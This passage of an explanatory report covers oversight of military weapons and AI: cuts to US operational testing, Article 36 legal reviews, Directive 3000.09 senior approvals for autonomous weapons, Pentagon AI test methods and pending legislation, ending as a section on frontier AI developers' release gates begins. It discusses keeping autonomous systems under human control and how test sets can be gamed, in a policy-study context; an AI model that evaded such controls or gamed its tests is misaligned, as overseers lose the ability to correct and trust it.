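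GAO's June 2026 audit describes how the cuts weakened oversight of even the shorter list. Action officers, who each assess particular programmes, told the auditors that they had taken on more work, sometimes in kinds of warfare they did not know, such as electronic warfare. The order also halted a support contract, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also lost some of the secure rooms it needs for classified programmes.

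The action officers warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Scanlon pointed out that GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a shortfall. That is weak reassurance, because an office that examines fewer weapons will document fewer faults even if the weapons are no better.

On 30 July 2026, the office took down the links to its public reports, which has also made outside checks harder. The department said this was to strengthen operational security. In mid-August, POGO could still open the files by using their exact addresses.

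### No comparison group

Nobody can say how many combat failures operational testing has prevented. When a test leads engineers to fix a fault, the failures it would have caused can't be counted because they never happen. An estimate would require comparing tested weapons with similar ones that entered service without operational testing, but weapons that skip it tend to be cheaper or more urgently needed. The M16 in Vietnam shows that a poorly tested weapon can fail badly, but it is only one case.

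Operational tests are often incomplete. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it assessed in fiscal 2025, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One cause of the shortfalls was that forces had received equipment before any operational test. DOT&E expects the AARGM-ER missile to enter service before its main operational test as well. One of the missile's three trials against simulated air defences in fiscal 2025 succeeded.

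A bad test result also has less effect when the military buys a system before testing is finished. According to a March 2026 article in The Aviationist, the US military took delivery of F-35 fighters in fiscal 2025 that had a major computer upgrade, TR-3, but were not ready for combat. The *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's fiscal 2004 report criticized the fielding of more systems that had proved unsuitable in tests.

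The rapid acquisition pathway could eventually provide a comparison, because many of its programmes get little outside scrutiny. In fiscal 2024 the DOT&E office reviewed test strategies for 45 of 97 such programmes and found eight inappropriate, mainly because they lacked the resources for realistic tests. It saw no strategy for the other 52, because the programme was still writing one or the office could not obtain it. A fair comparison would need records of how both groups perform in service, using the same definition of failure.

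## What does a legal weapons review decide, and when?

A legal weapons review decides whether a state could use a new weapon without breaking international law and, if so, under what conditions. The main treaty on the subject requires its parties to review a weapon while they study, develop or buy it, and before it enters service. An American official may approve full production of a weapon that failed its operational test, but no official can lawfully field one that international law forbids in all circumstances.

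### Article 36

The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. According to the lawyers Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), some negotiators wanted an international body to assess new weapons. That proposal won little support, so Article 36 leaves each state to judge its own.

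A state must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that a state must not field a weapon that is unlawful in all circumstances and must restrict the use of one that is unlawful in only some. The reviewer must consider every rule of international law that binds the state. Most of the relevant rules belong to international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, but some belong to human rights and environmental law.

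Article 36 does not specify who carries out the review or how. Some states have standing committees, and others ask a single official. The article does not require the reviewer to be independent of the officials who want the weapon, in the way that the US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is. It also binds only states, so it does not require an AI company to review an office agent before releasing it.

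More than 170 states belong to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. The true number may be higher because states usually keep their reviews secret. Even so, many parties are probably ignoring the obligation.

### The United States and other non-parties

The United States and Israel have not joined Protocol I, but both review new weapons as a matter of policy. The US must still obey the weapons treaties it has joined and the customary law of war, so it has a practical reason to check a weapon before paying for thousands of copies. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that legal reviews were the best way for a state to make sure it uses only lawful weapons.

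A state can abandon a policy more easily than a treaty obligation. A US Defense Secretary could narrow the department's reviews without breaching Article 36, which does not bind the United States, but an Australian minister who did the same might put Australia in breach. Lawyers have therefore looked for a duty that binds every state.

A duty to review weapons may come from customary international law, the rules that states follow consistently because they believe the law requires it. These rules bind even states that never signed the relevant treaty. So many states have joined Protocol I that it is hard to tell whether they would review weapons without it. International courts have sometimes accepted very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, especially when an earlier treaty contained the same rule. An 1868 declaration on explosive projectiles already included a review obligation.

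Buchan sees two problems with this argument. First, most parties to the treaty do not seem to carry out reviews. Second, the practice of states outside the treaty deserves particular weight, and one of them, the United States, has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", even though it does carry out reviews. On this evidence, the case for a customary duty is weak.

The better argument relies on Common Article 1, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions and obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for them. Goussac and Liivoja argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (July 2026) that a state fails to take a reasonable step to prevent violations if it fields a military AI system without assessing whether anyone could use it lawfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar view, and Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires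 a review before fielding.

A duty to review weapons under Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions would differ in scope from the duty in Article 36. Buchan points out that it covers only humanitarian law and does not require reviews during early study or development. Goussac and Liivoja stress that it applies to existing weapons as well as new ones and continues after fielding, which suits software that changes in service. A government could still argue that Common Article 1 does not mention weapons reviews, and that it meets its obligation in other ways, such as training its troops.

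### When the review takes place

Article 36 applies during the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a weapon, where adoption means entry into service. A review of an early concept can be brief because there is little to examine. Buchan expects a more intensive review during development, then a quicker check before service if the earlier findings were favourable. Starting early lets designers remove an unlawful feature before anyone builds it.

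A state that buys a finished weapon has to conduct its own review, even if the seller's government has already approved it. Different treaties may bind the buyer, or its forces may plan to combine the weapon with equipment the seller never considered. Manufacturers can also exaggerate a weapon's accuracy. The United Kingdom reviews equipment it buys from abroad even when another country's forces already use it.

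The duty to review software developed for civilian use begins later. If a government develops surveillance software for its police, the duty begins when the government decides that the software would be useful in war. Buchan also thinks a state must repeat a review when its legal obligations change, for example because it has joined a new treaty.

### The steps of a review

Suppose a party to the Protocol wants the invented drone from the earlier example, which finds enemy vehicles and sends their positions to an artillery unit. It also wants a second version that carries missiles and selects its own targets.

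The reviewer first has to decide whether Article 36 applies. A weapon is an instrument for attacking people or objects, so an armed drone clearly counts. Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, which lawyers usually define as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. An unarmed drone that finds targets for artillery fits that definition, but one that only maps terrain does not. The article also covers "methods" of warfare, which are general ways of using weapons, such as attacking with a swarm of drones.

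Buchan applies this definition to Lavender and Gospel, two AI systems that Israel has used in Gaza to suggest people and buildings to attack. Humans make the final decisions, but Buchan still classes both systems as means of warfare because their output helps determine the choice of targets. If that is right, a state cannot avoid a review simply by having a person approve each strike.

Next, the reviewer looks for a rule that bans or restricts this kind of weapon. An artillery shell filled with nerve gas would fail this step because the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits it. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano note in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that no treaty or customary rule currently prohibits AI systems as such. The armed drone would therefore pass unless its missiles were a banned type.

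If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules. One prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, which means harm to combatants beyond what the military purpose requires. This rule mostly concerns what the warhead does to a human body, so it makes little difference whether a person or a computer aims the missile. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous weapon that starts fires. Since the rule protects people, a reviewer could forbid using the weapon against personnel but allow it against structures and empty vehicles.

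Another general rule prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The reviewer asks whether forces can direct the weapon at a military target and limit its effects to that target. Vestner and Borgesano give the example of a cyber tool that attacks everyone who visits a website, whether or not they are combatants. An armed drone that attacked any moving vehicle might fail for the same reason if its operators could not confine it to an area without civilians. Reviewers also check for widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

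A weapon that passes these steps may still be lawful only in certain places or against certain targets, so the reviewer has to specify the conditions. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and does not have to anticipate every misuse, so a rifle does not fail the review just because a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it.

Lawyers disagree about whether a review should include the Martens Clause, under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. If the clause were a separate test, reviewers might have to reject weapons that choose human targets without human control. Buchan thinks state practice does not support that reading and regards the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules. The United States has also denied that the clause prohibits any particular weapon.

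### Why autonomous weapons bring in the law of targeting

With an ordinary weapon, most legal judgements come at the time of an attack. The commander must apply three principles:

- distinction: direct the attack at a military target;
- proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage;
- precautions: do everything feasible to reduce harm to civilians.

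Whether an attack complies with targeting law depends on facts that a reviewer cannot know years in advance, such as whether a bus is passing. A reviewer of a rifle can leave that judgement to whoever fires it, but an armed drone may launch a missile without anyone looking at the target just beforehand. Vestner and Borgesano therefore argue that reviews should cover targeting law when a system makes that judgement itself.

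Commanders could weigh military advantage against civilian lives beforehand if they limit the drone tightly enough, so the reviewer does not necessarily have to find that the drone can make that judgement itself. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, proposed in its December 2025 draft to restrict the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. A commander who knows that an area will contain only tanks for the next hour has already answered most of the legal questions. These limits amount to an operating envelope, and the legal approval applies only within it.

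### What test results can settle

A reviewer needs test data to predict what a weapon will do, but good results do not make the weapon lawful. The nerve-gas shell would be unlawful even if it worked perfectly. In the unarmed drone's operational test, most failures, such as lost radio links, wasted time without endangering civilians, so they would not make the drone unlawful.

The kind of error therefore matters more to a reviewer than the overall success rate. Suppose that in tests the armed drone identifies 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. Even if those rates hold everywhere, its results would differ greatly between two places that each have 1,000 vehicles but very different mixes of military and civilian ones.

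| Where it flies | Military vehicles present | Civilian vehicles present | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Desert front line | 900 | 100 | 855 | 2 |
| Road near a town | 20 | 980 | 19 | about 20 |

Near the town, about half the vehicles the drone attacked would be civilian, even though the drone and its test results had not changed. A reviewer might approve it for the desert, subject to further precautions, and forbid its use on the road. The law sets no percentage for deciding this, so the reviewer has to use judgement, whereas an engineer could compare a result with the specification.

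Buchan gives a similar example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in conditions where it can distinguish combatants from civilians.

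Buchan also worries that when developers cannot explain why an AI system works, a good test record "may be more luck than judgement". Luck is unlikely to explain thousands of correct results under the same conditions. The real danger is that the system relies on some feature of the test range that will be missing in battle. An enemy could also exploit its weaknesses, for example by changing the appearance of a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. Simulations help only in part because, as Vestner and Borgesano note, real conditions are difficult to reproduce.

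### Three national procedures

Buchan quotes official documents that show how practice in Australia and the United Kingdom, which are parties to Protocol I, differs from practice in the United States.

| | Australia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Article 36 | Article 36 | Department of Defense policy |
| What it reviews | Weapons, means and methods | Weapons, means and methods | Weapons and weapon systems |
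| Notable practice | May approve a weapon as generally lawful with "employment considerations" | Considers likely future changes in the law | An Army regulation of 1979 counts only parts that directly injure or damage |
| After approval | Plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service | Reviews again after any change in use or capability | The Army regulation also provides for reviewing changes |

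The difference in coverage matters most for systems that help people choose targets. Australia and the United Kingdom would have to review the unarmed drone if they accept the usual definition of a means of warfare. The drone would probably not need review under the US Army's 1979 definition, because the artillery shell does the damage. The Netherlands and Switzerland take a broader view of what counts as part of a weapon, and would include a targeting sensor when reviewing the missile system that depends on it.

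The United Kingdom considers how the law may change partly to avoid spending money on a weapon that a new treaty would soon prohibit. Article 36 does not require such forecasts.

### Four difficulties with military AI

Goussac and Liivoja identify four features of military AI that make it hard to review: its breadth, its iterative development, its doubtful reliability and the role of industry. They had already proposed several adaptations in their 2025 article.

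AI is hard to review partly because armed forces use it for many purposes, from intelligence to command. A surveillance system may raise privacy questions under human rights law, and a system that informs a decision to go to war involves the law of self-defence. Reviewers who know only the rules on weapons may miss these issues. Goussac and Liivoja recommend a functional approach, in which reviewers list what a system does and check whether international law regulates each function. Reviewers would then spend less time arguing over whether the system is technically a "weapon". This approach would bring unarmed drones into review everywhere, but it would also give reviewers many more systems to examine.

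In iterative development, engineers keep retraining and updating a system after it enters service, but a review usually takes place at a fixed point. Lawyers have to decide when a change makes the system "new" enough for another review. Goussac and Liivoja want states to plan when reviews will happen in their faster purchasing processes, so that lawyers are involved before the decision.

To judge whether a system's use would be lawful, a reviewer must foresee its effects, which is harder when its reliability is in doubt. The system's reasoning may be hidden, its performance may drop in unfamiliar conditions, and someone may have tampered with its training data. Better tests would help, but they may not remove the uncertainty. If uncertainty remains, Buchan suggests that reviewers should impose strict conditions, such as defensive use only, use in stable surroundings or constant human control.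 If those conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the system.

Industry often holds the test data and expertise that the reviewer needs. A company may withhold them to protect trade secrets or avoid liability, and security rules can also block access. The state still has the legal duty to review the weapon. Goussac and Liivoja advise governments to plan how they will use companies' information and to deal with contractual barriers. The best time is presumably before signing the contract, when the government can still buy from another company.

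They also describe the review as one part of a wider decision. A finding that the expected use is unlawful should overrule any advice in favour of the weapon. If the review finds that use lawful, officials can still reject the weapon on technical, ethical or strategic grounds.

### Essential but insufficient

Goussac and Liivoja conclude that legal reviews of military AI are essential but insufficient. They consider reviews essential because the law requires them and because no international inspectors check military AI as they do nuclear and chemical weapons. A state that explains how it conducts reviews can give others some reason to trust its weapons, even if it keeps the results secret. Governments have begun to do this. Officials presented their national practices at a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon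 Systems* (2025). This openness offers limited reassurance because outsiders still cannot tell whether a state follows its procedure properly.

Reviews are insufficient partly because of the four difficulties, but better procedures would not solve the whole problem, because reviewers apply existing law. If states disagree about how much human control the law should require, or which uses of AI it should forbid, their reviewers can competently examine the same drone and reach opposite conclusions.

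States have been discussing those questions under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The expert group's December 2025 draft said only that states "should" review autonomous weapons and any changes that significantly affect how the weapons select and attack targets. It listed these reviews as a step for states to take "in addition to their legal obligations". In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch wanted those words deleted because Article 36 already legally requires many states to conduct reviews.

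The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, the delegate of Türkiye, which is not a party to Protocol I, listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used the word "must". Türkiye accepted the paragraph on the understanding that each state would review weapons according to its own existing obligations, and denied that its agreement made the text customary law. The stronger wording may therefore add little to the obligations of states outside the Protocol.

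The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without agreement on binding rules. Governments decided to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). According to a campaigner's account, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and the conference left the accord's legal status open (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The decision created no new duty to review autonomous weapons and no common standard for reviewers to apply.

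## What further approvals and tests do autonomous and AI-enabled weapons face?

The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. These approvals are in addition to the production decisions, operational tests and legal reviews that other weapons go through. They are not required for cyber weapons, unarmed systems or weapons that attack only the targets an operator has chosen. The department has also issued instructions for testing AI in military equipment, but they do not cover generative AI, the technology behind most general-purpose agents.

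### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the rules for senior reviews and replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon whose operator is watching and can stop an attack still counts, if the weapon would otherwise go ahead without more instructions.

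A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of one model. If an officer sends the armed drone from the earlier example to destroy three tanks on a certain road, the drone is acting semi-autonomously, even if it steers itself and decides when to fire. If the officer tells it to destroy any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres, it is acting autonomously, because it selects the tanks to attack.

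How some weapons are classified depends on how crews use them. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that its sensor will see only the chosen targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. A crude gun that fires at anything crossing a beam would therefore count as autonomous, while a missile with excellent image recognition might not.

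### The two approvals

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary in charge of research in the first review and the under secretary in charge of acquisition in the second.

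| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations of the weapon, its controls and its training have shown that they can |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon is designed to keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator; its planned use takes account of risks to non-targets | The general testing rules cover time and area |
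| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | The safeguards are in place, and so is a system for spotting changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy to understand and switch off |
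| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first approval mostly concerns designs and plans, since there may be little else to examine. The second requires evidence from the weapon and the people who will use it. The legal reviews follow the same pattern. A preliminary review of the armed drone might find that it could be lawful if its operators can confine it to a small area. The full review would then consider whether the finished drone stays within that area.

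The requirement for quick reprogramming reflects an expectation that some unintended behaviour will appear only after fielding. Engineers must be able to correct it in time, and the armed forces must keep watching for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. The weapon needs both approvals again if a change takes it outside what the officials approved.

A refusal by these officials stops the weapon, unlike an unfavourable report from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The department's flow chart for the process ends with an instruction not to develop or field a system that the review has not approved. The Director has no vote, but the Director's office has a representative on the working group that advises the three officials.

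The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it does not itself set a minimum accuracy or reliability for a weapon. Officials must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the military objective, but they do not have to reduce it to the lowest possible level.

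### When the approvals apply

Formal development begins at Milestone B for a major programme and after a preliminary design review for others. The first approval comes before the department commits to a full design, when changes are still fairly cheap. It does not control early research, because engineers may have spent years on prototypes by then.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the department acquired it. It does not include tests, exercises or experiments. A prototype from a rapid programme therefore needs approval before troops take it into combat. This requirement partly closes a gap in the testing law, which lets the department send early units into operational use before the Director has reported.

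The directive's testing rules cover more weapons than the senior review does. They apply to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon under the directive, whichever acquisition pathway it takes. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. The armed forces must do this testing even when the weapon is not on the Director's oversight list and no outside office checks their plans.

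### Exemptions

Some systems fall outside Directive 3000.09 altogether:

- cyber capabilities;
- unarmed platforms;
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually;
- mines and unexploded ordnance;
- autonomous systems that are not weapons.

Other weapons must follow its design and testing rules but do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
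- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and ships, again firing only at equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A few invented cases show how the exemptions work.

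| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An unarmed drone that finds vehicles for artillery | No | The directive does not cover unarmed platforms |
| An armed drone that can attack only targets an officer has picked | No | It has no autonomous mode |
| An armed drone that hunts for any tank of a certain model | Yes | It selects targets itself |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship | No | It defends people against a sudden attack and fires at equipment |
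| The same gun, set to fire at swimmers | Yes | The exemption does not cover attacks on people |
| Software that picks and attacks enemy computers | No | The directive does not cover cyber capabilities |

The exemption for defensive weapons exists because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But supervision does not always prevent fatal errors. Patriot batteries killed three friendly aircrew in 2003, and a Patriot battery protecting a base from missiles would probably qualify for the exemption. The designers of such a weapon would still have to test it realistically, but the three officials would not have to examine the results.

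The unarmed drone is exempt because a separate crew fires the artillery. But if the crew trusts the drone's reports and has no other view of the target, a mistake by the drone could have much the same result as a mistake by an armed one. The directive's exemption makes sense only if the crew has the time and information to catch the mistake.

The service that wants a weapon also plays a large part in deciding whether it needs review. The military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must submit any weapon that requires approval. The working group advises them on doubtful cases only if they ask. Acquisition rules are supposed to make them record why a weapon is exempt, so that auditors can at least check the reasons.

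### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. The directive does not define "urgent" or put a time limit on the waiver, so a weapon could stay in service long after the need has passed.

The waiver covers only the senior review. The directive's testing rules and the separate requirement for a legal review still apply.

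Congress has added some checks of its own. The Congressional Research Service lists three:

- the department must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, with its reasons;
- it must report every year until the end of 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons;
- under the 2026 defence act, it must notify Congress of any waiver.

These laws tell Congress what the department has done, but they do not require the department to keep the review.

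### How many weapons have gone through it?

No official public figure exists for how many weapons the three officials have reviewed, approved or refused. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. The defence committees may learn more from the annual reports.

Without those numbers, outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is. A record with no refusals could mean that the officials approve everything, that the services drop weak proposals before submitting them, or that the services design weapons to fit an exemption. The Director's office, by contrast, has published counts of its unfavourable verdicts.

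### How testers examine AI

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), explains how to test AI-enabled systems. Live-fire testing covers what a weapon does to its target and how well a system survives attack. The manual is needed because AI models learn their decision rules from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, so testers have to check whether the learned rules will still work in battle.

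The manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset. In the table, the invented figures come from a model that recognises vehicles in the drone's pictures.

| Dataset | What it is for | Do developers see it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes | 50,000 pictures from American test ranges |
| Validation | Checking how well it learns and adjusting its settings | Yes | 5,000 similar pictures |
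| Test | Measuring what the trained model can do | Yes; testers use it too | 5,000 pictures kept back until training ends |
| Independent test | Checking the model on examples its developers have not seen | No | 1,000 pictures from realistic missions |

Testers withhold the independent set because developers who knew its contents could adjust the model until it did well on those pictures, without making it any better at recognising vehicles elsewhere. The set must share no examples with the other three. It should include some familiar conditions, some new ones, and perhaps some faulty inputs.

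Suppose the model gets 93% of the shared test pictures right. On the independent set, it gets 824 of 1,000 right, or 82%. Testers can find out why by separating the results:

| Independent test pictures | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar conditions | 552 of 600 | 92% |
| Snow, smoke or camouflage | 272 of 400 | 68% |

The model does almost as well as before on unseen pictures of familiar conditions, so it has probably not just memorised the developers' examples. It struggles with unfamiliar conditions, so the developers need pictures of snow and smoke. Until they fix the model, commanders should know not to rely on it in those conditions. The testers could not have learned this from the overall figure of 82%, which would also change if they had included more snow.

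The independent set also has to grow to cover more of the conditions a weapon may meet. Developers who see a score after every attempt can gradually learn what the hidden pictures contain, and adding new pictures makes this harder.

### From the model to its operators

Testers may examine the model by itself, but they must also examine it inside the complete system. The Department of Defense warns that training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models on different runs. Engineers may also have to compress a model to fit a drone's small processor, and the compressed version may perform differently, so a good laboratory score does not establish how the drone will behave.

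Tests of the complete system check how the model works with the sensors, the other software and the people using them. Testers also have to consider the consequences of errors, not just how often they happen.

The evaluation of the human-machine team covers how easy the system is to use, how quickly it responds, how often it does its assigned task correctly and how often it does something unintended. It also covers the operator's workload. For example, if the drone flags 60 vehicles an hour and an operator needs two minutes to check each one, the operator can check only 30. The other 30 wait or go to the artillery unchecked. Testers would miss this problem if they measured only the model's accuracy.

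Testers also consider the department's five ethical principles for AI, which call for it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Some are easier to test than others. For example, testers can try in the field to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is part of the "governable" principle. The "responsible" principle is harder to test because it concerns the care that staff take, which depends at least as much on the organisation as on the machine.

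### Generative AI is excluded

Manual 5000.101 mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The department planned to update the manual once methods for testing these two kinds of AI had matured. General-purpose agents normally rely on generative models, and developers often train them with reinforcement learning.

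A weapon must meet the other rules despite the exclusion. If engineers used a generative model to choose the armed drone's targets, the drone would still need both senior approvals, realistic tests and a legal review, but testers would have to work out many of the test methods themselves.

The department's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing differs in scope from the operational-testing manual because it covers only systems that act physically. An image-recognition program that advises analysts could therefore fall under only the manual, while a drone run by a generative model could fall under only the guidebook, and an AI agent that does office work would fall under neither.

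These gaps matter for the department's own agents. Its Agent Network programme uses agents to offer options to commanders, and such an agent does not need senior review if it is not part of a weapon. If engineers connected it to a weapon so that it suggested or ranked targets, the combination could count as semi-autonomous. It would then have to meet the directive's design and testing rules, but it still would not need senior review as long as an operator selected the targets.

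The ethical principles do cover the department's use of AI outside weapons. The reliability principle calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Both are straightforward for a program that recognises tanks, but harder for an agent that staff can ask to do almost anything. The principle does not specify which tests such an agent must pass.

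Congress has considered more detailed rules. *S. 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, has a section on using AI agents "at scale and speed", followed by one on security standards for the department's AI agents.

### A push for more autonomous weapons

While lawmakers worked on these rules, the department was reorganising to buy and use more uncrewed weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to create a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to its leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone work under a single four-star headquarters.

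*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set the command's timetable. The department plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command begin operating by 1 October. It needs Congress to authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the Secretary could delegate existing powers without new legislation. The deadlines Vincent describes concern staff, guidance and legal authority, not testing.

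The new command could complicate the senior review, though it would not remove it. Hegseth wants the command to have powers like those of a military service, but the directive does not list it among the organisations that must submit weapons for approval, because it did not exist in 2023. If Congress lets the command buy its own weapons, the department should add it to the list. The command would also have an obvious reason to interpret the exemptions broadly, since its purpose is to get drones into service quickly.

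### Writing the review into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill on 10 June 2026 by 18 votes to 9. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the existing senior review into law and set criteria for testing. It would also:

- require ways for people to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control;
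- require records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Most of this text came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Parts came from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, he wanted to keep people in authority over lethal force. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so its bill sets conditions for using them more widely.

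The Director's office would have to ensure that these systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts. But the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, on top of earlier staff losses. Unless Congress restores the money, the office would have fewer people to examine a larger number of systems.

Senate Democrats then blocked the bill on 14 July over the war with Iran, a dispute unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The vote to limit debate on taking it up failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). That version separately requires the department to update its policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned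 Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

The latest action listed in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a motion on 27 July to take up the Senate bill. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act, which suggests that negotiations were still unfinished. Delays are common. Since fiscal 1977, annual defence acts have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began.

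### Arguments over the rules

The best argument for putting the review into law is that the department could not then abandon it on its own. At present, the department can rewrite the directive and explain the change to Congress afterwards. A law would also outlast the officials who support it, but it would be harder to correct if its definitions were poor. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the department's definitions need an update.

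"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is another disputed phrase. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government defended the phrase as flexible, because the right level varies between weapons and situations. The crew of a ship under missile attack cannot deliberate over every shot, while a commander planning a drone strike may have hours. The government also distinguishes judgement from manual control, so a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, even if nobody approves each target.

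Flexibility makes sense for the policy as a whole, but it makes individual decisions hard to check. Two officials could agree on every test result for a drone and still disagree about whether its operators have enough influence. The Senate bill would help by listing controls that a weapon must have. The department could also publish, at least in general terms, what it has accepted as appropriate for different kinds of weapon.

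The bill's supervision requirement could be a problem where jamming has cut off communications, because an operator cannot supervise or stop a drone without a link to it. The ability to fight in those conditions is one of the main military reasons for building autonomous weapons. A strict reading of the bill might therefore rule out the most useful ones, while a loose reading might require only that supervision be possible before the link fails. The drone could be designed to stop attacking when it loses contact, but an enemy could then disable it with a jammer.

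About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, citing operational risk, doubts about accountability and the difficulty of complying with the law of war. The US government opposes a ban and argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. Tests can help settle that claim for a particular weapon in particular conditions, but not whether it is acceptable for a machine to choose which people to kill. The senior review leaves that question to the three officials' judgement.

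## What gates do developers put before general-purpose agents today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make separate decisions about training an advanced model, using it inside the company and releasing it to the public. Their own executives have the final say on release. If tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities, the company usually adds safeguards and writes a fuller justification. The companies promise to hold the model back in only a few situations.

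Most of the rules are in each company's frontier safety framework, a published policy that links a model's measured capabilities to safeguards and release decisions. These frameworks apply to models, so they affect an agent mainly through the model inside it.

### The decisions in order

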